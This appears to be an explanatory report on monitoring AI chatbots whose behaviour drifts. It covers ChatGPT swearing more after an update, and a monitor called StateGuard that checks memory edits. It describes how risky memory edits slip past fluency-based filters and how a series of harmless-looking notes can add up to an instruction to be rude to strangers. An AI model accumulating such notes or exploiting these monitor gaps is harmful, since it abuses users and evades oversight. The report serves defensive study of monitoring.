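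OpenAI had updated its Model Spec, the public document on how its models should behave, that same week. Under the Spec, models should avoid swearing by default, but context or a user's history can override this guideline. OpenAI might therefore have intended the change, or it might have been a side effect of an update meant to make ChatGPT more conversational. ChatGPT might also have adapted to people who talk informally. Any user could run tests to help distinguish these explanations.

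| Explanation | New account, formal chat | New account, informal chat | Old account, formal chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI made swearing more common everywhere | Swears more | Swears more | Swears more |
| An update had that effect by accident | Swears more | Swears more | Swears more |
| An update made ChatGPT match tone more closely | No change | Swears more | No change, unless memory holds informal notes |
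| Only the user's stored notes changed | No change | No change | Swears more |

The first two rows are identical, so no outside experiment can distinguish an intended change from an accident. Testing the other rows requires comparing new answers with answers from before the change, which few users will have saved. Several people noticed the change within days, which counts against stored notes as the only cause, but people also look for a change once they have heard about it. OpenAI could settle the question by running the same conversations on the old and new versions, with and without memory.

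### Monitors for memory and conversations

A company that stores notes or allows long conversations can watch for trouble in several places.

| Monitor | What it can catch | What it misses | Who sees private text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check on each memory write | A harmful note, before the system uses it | Change spread over many harmless-looking notes | The auditing model |
| Comparison with an older copy of the memory | Slow accumulation | Escalation within one conversation | Whoever keeps and compares the copies |
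| Scoring of whole conversations | Rising hostility | A note that does harm only later | The scoring model, and people who review its flags |
| Reset | Nothing, but it removes the stored cause | Faults in the weights or the company's instructions | Nobody |

After each exchange, StateGuard lists the lines added to the protected files, and an outside model decides whether to keep or undo them. In its strongest form, three models instructed to look for the three kinds of weakened caution vote on the decision. This version missed 4 to 5 percent of the risky edits but undid 49 to 61 percent of the harmless ones. An older kind of filter, which looks for text to which a language model assigns a low probability, missed at least 90 percent of the risky edits because they were fluent and ordinary.

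The near-zero Harm Scores are therefore less impressive than they look, since undoing every edit would bring the score to exactly zero. If 5 percent of an agent's edits were risky, then out of 1,000 edits StateGuard would undo about 48 of the 50 risky ones and, at a false-positive rate of 59 percent, about 560 of the 950 harmless ones. The agent would lose most of what its user told it. Xu and colleagues suggest asking the user to confirm doubtful edits instead of undoing them. But the user in their traced conversation had asked for the risky defaults and would presumably have confirmed them. People who receive a dozen needless requests for every useful one also soon stop reading them.

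The checks cost only 0.20 to 0.36 US cents per run, or at most $3,600 for a million runs. Privacy is a bigger obstacle than cost, because the three-model version of StateGuard sends personal notes to models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. A company could instead run a model on its own servers or on the user's device, but it would have to measure the error rates again.

Checking each edit separately can also miss a series of notes that is harmful only as a whole. An agent might record over several months that its user likes directness, finds politeness tedious, enjoys being teased, and wants the same style used with everyone. Together, these notes amount to an instruction to be rude to strangers. Comparing the memory with the version its user first approved would reveal the whole change, just as a fixed baseline catches drift that weekly comparisons miss. But the company would have to keep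 old copies, which might include details the user has since deleted. Xu and colleagues restored the files after every conversation, so their experiments don't show how notes build up over months.

Scoring whole conversations takes more computing than scoring single replies. If a guard model rereads everything after each turn, it reads 300 turns' worth of text in a 24-turn conversation instead of 24. The company can avoid most of this extra computing by scoring only once at the end, but by then the user has read the abuse. People who check the flags will also read some very personal conversations.

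Resets are crude but don't require anyone to recognise abuse. Starting a new chat clears the conversation but normally leaves the memory in place, so the user or company must also delete the memory or restore an older copy. The user then loses whatever was useful in the deleted or replaced memory. No such reset would have fixed Grok's fault, because it was in xAI's instructions.

A company could also test users' personalised copies of a chatbot without letting anyone read their notes. It would load the notes of a random sample of consenting users into a sealed copy of the chatbot, run a probe set with and without them, save nothing and report only the number of abusive answers. With 100 inputs and 10,000 users, testing both conditions would take two million answers. If one user in 1,000 had notes that raised the abuse rate to 20 percent, the sample would contain about ten such users. A classifier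 with 66 percent recall and a 1 percent false-positive rate would flag about 14 of the 100 answers generated with each of these users' notes, compared with about one for a typical harmless copy.
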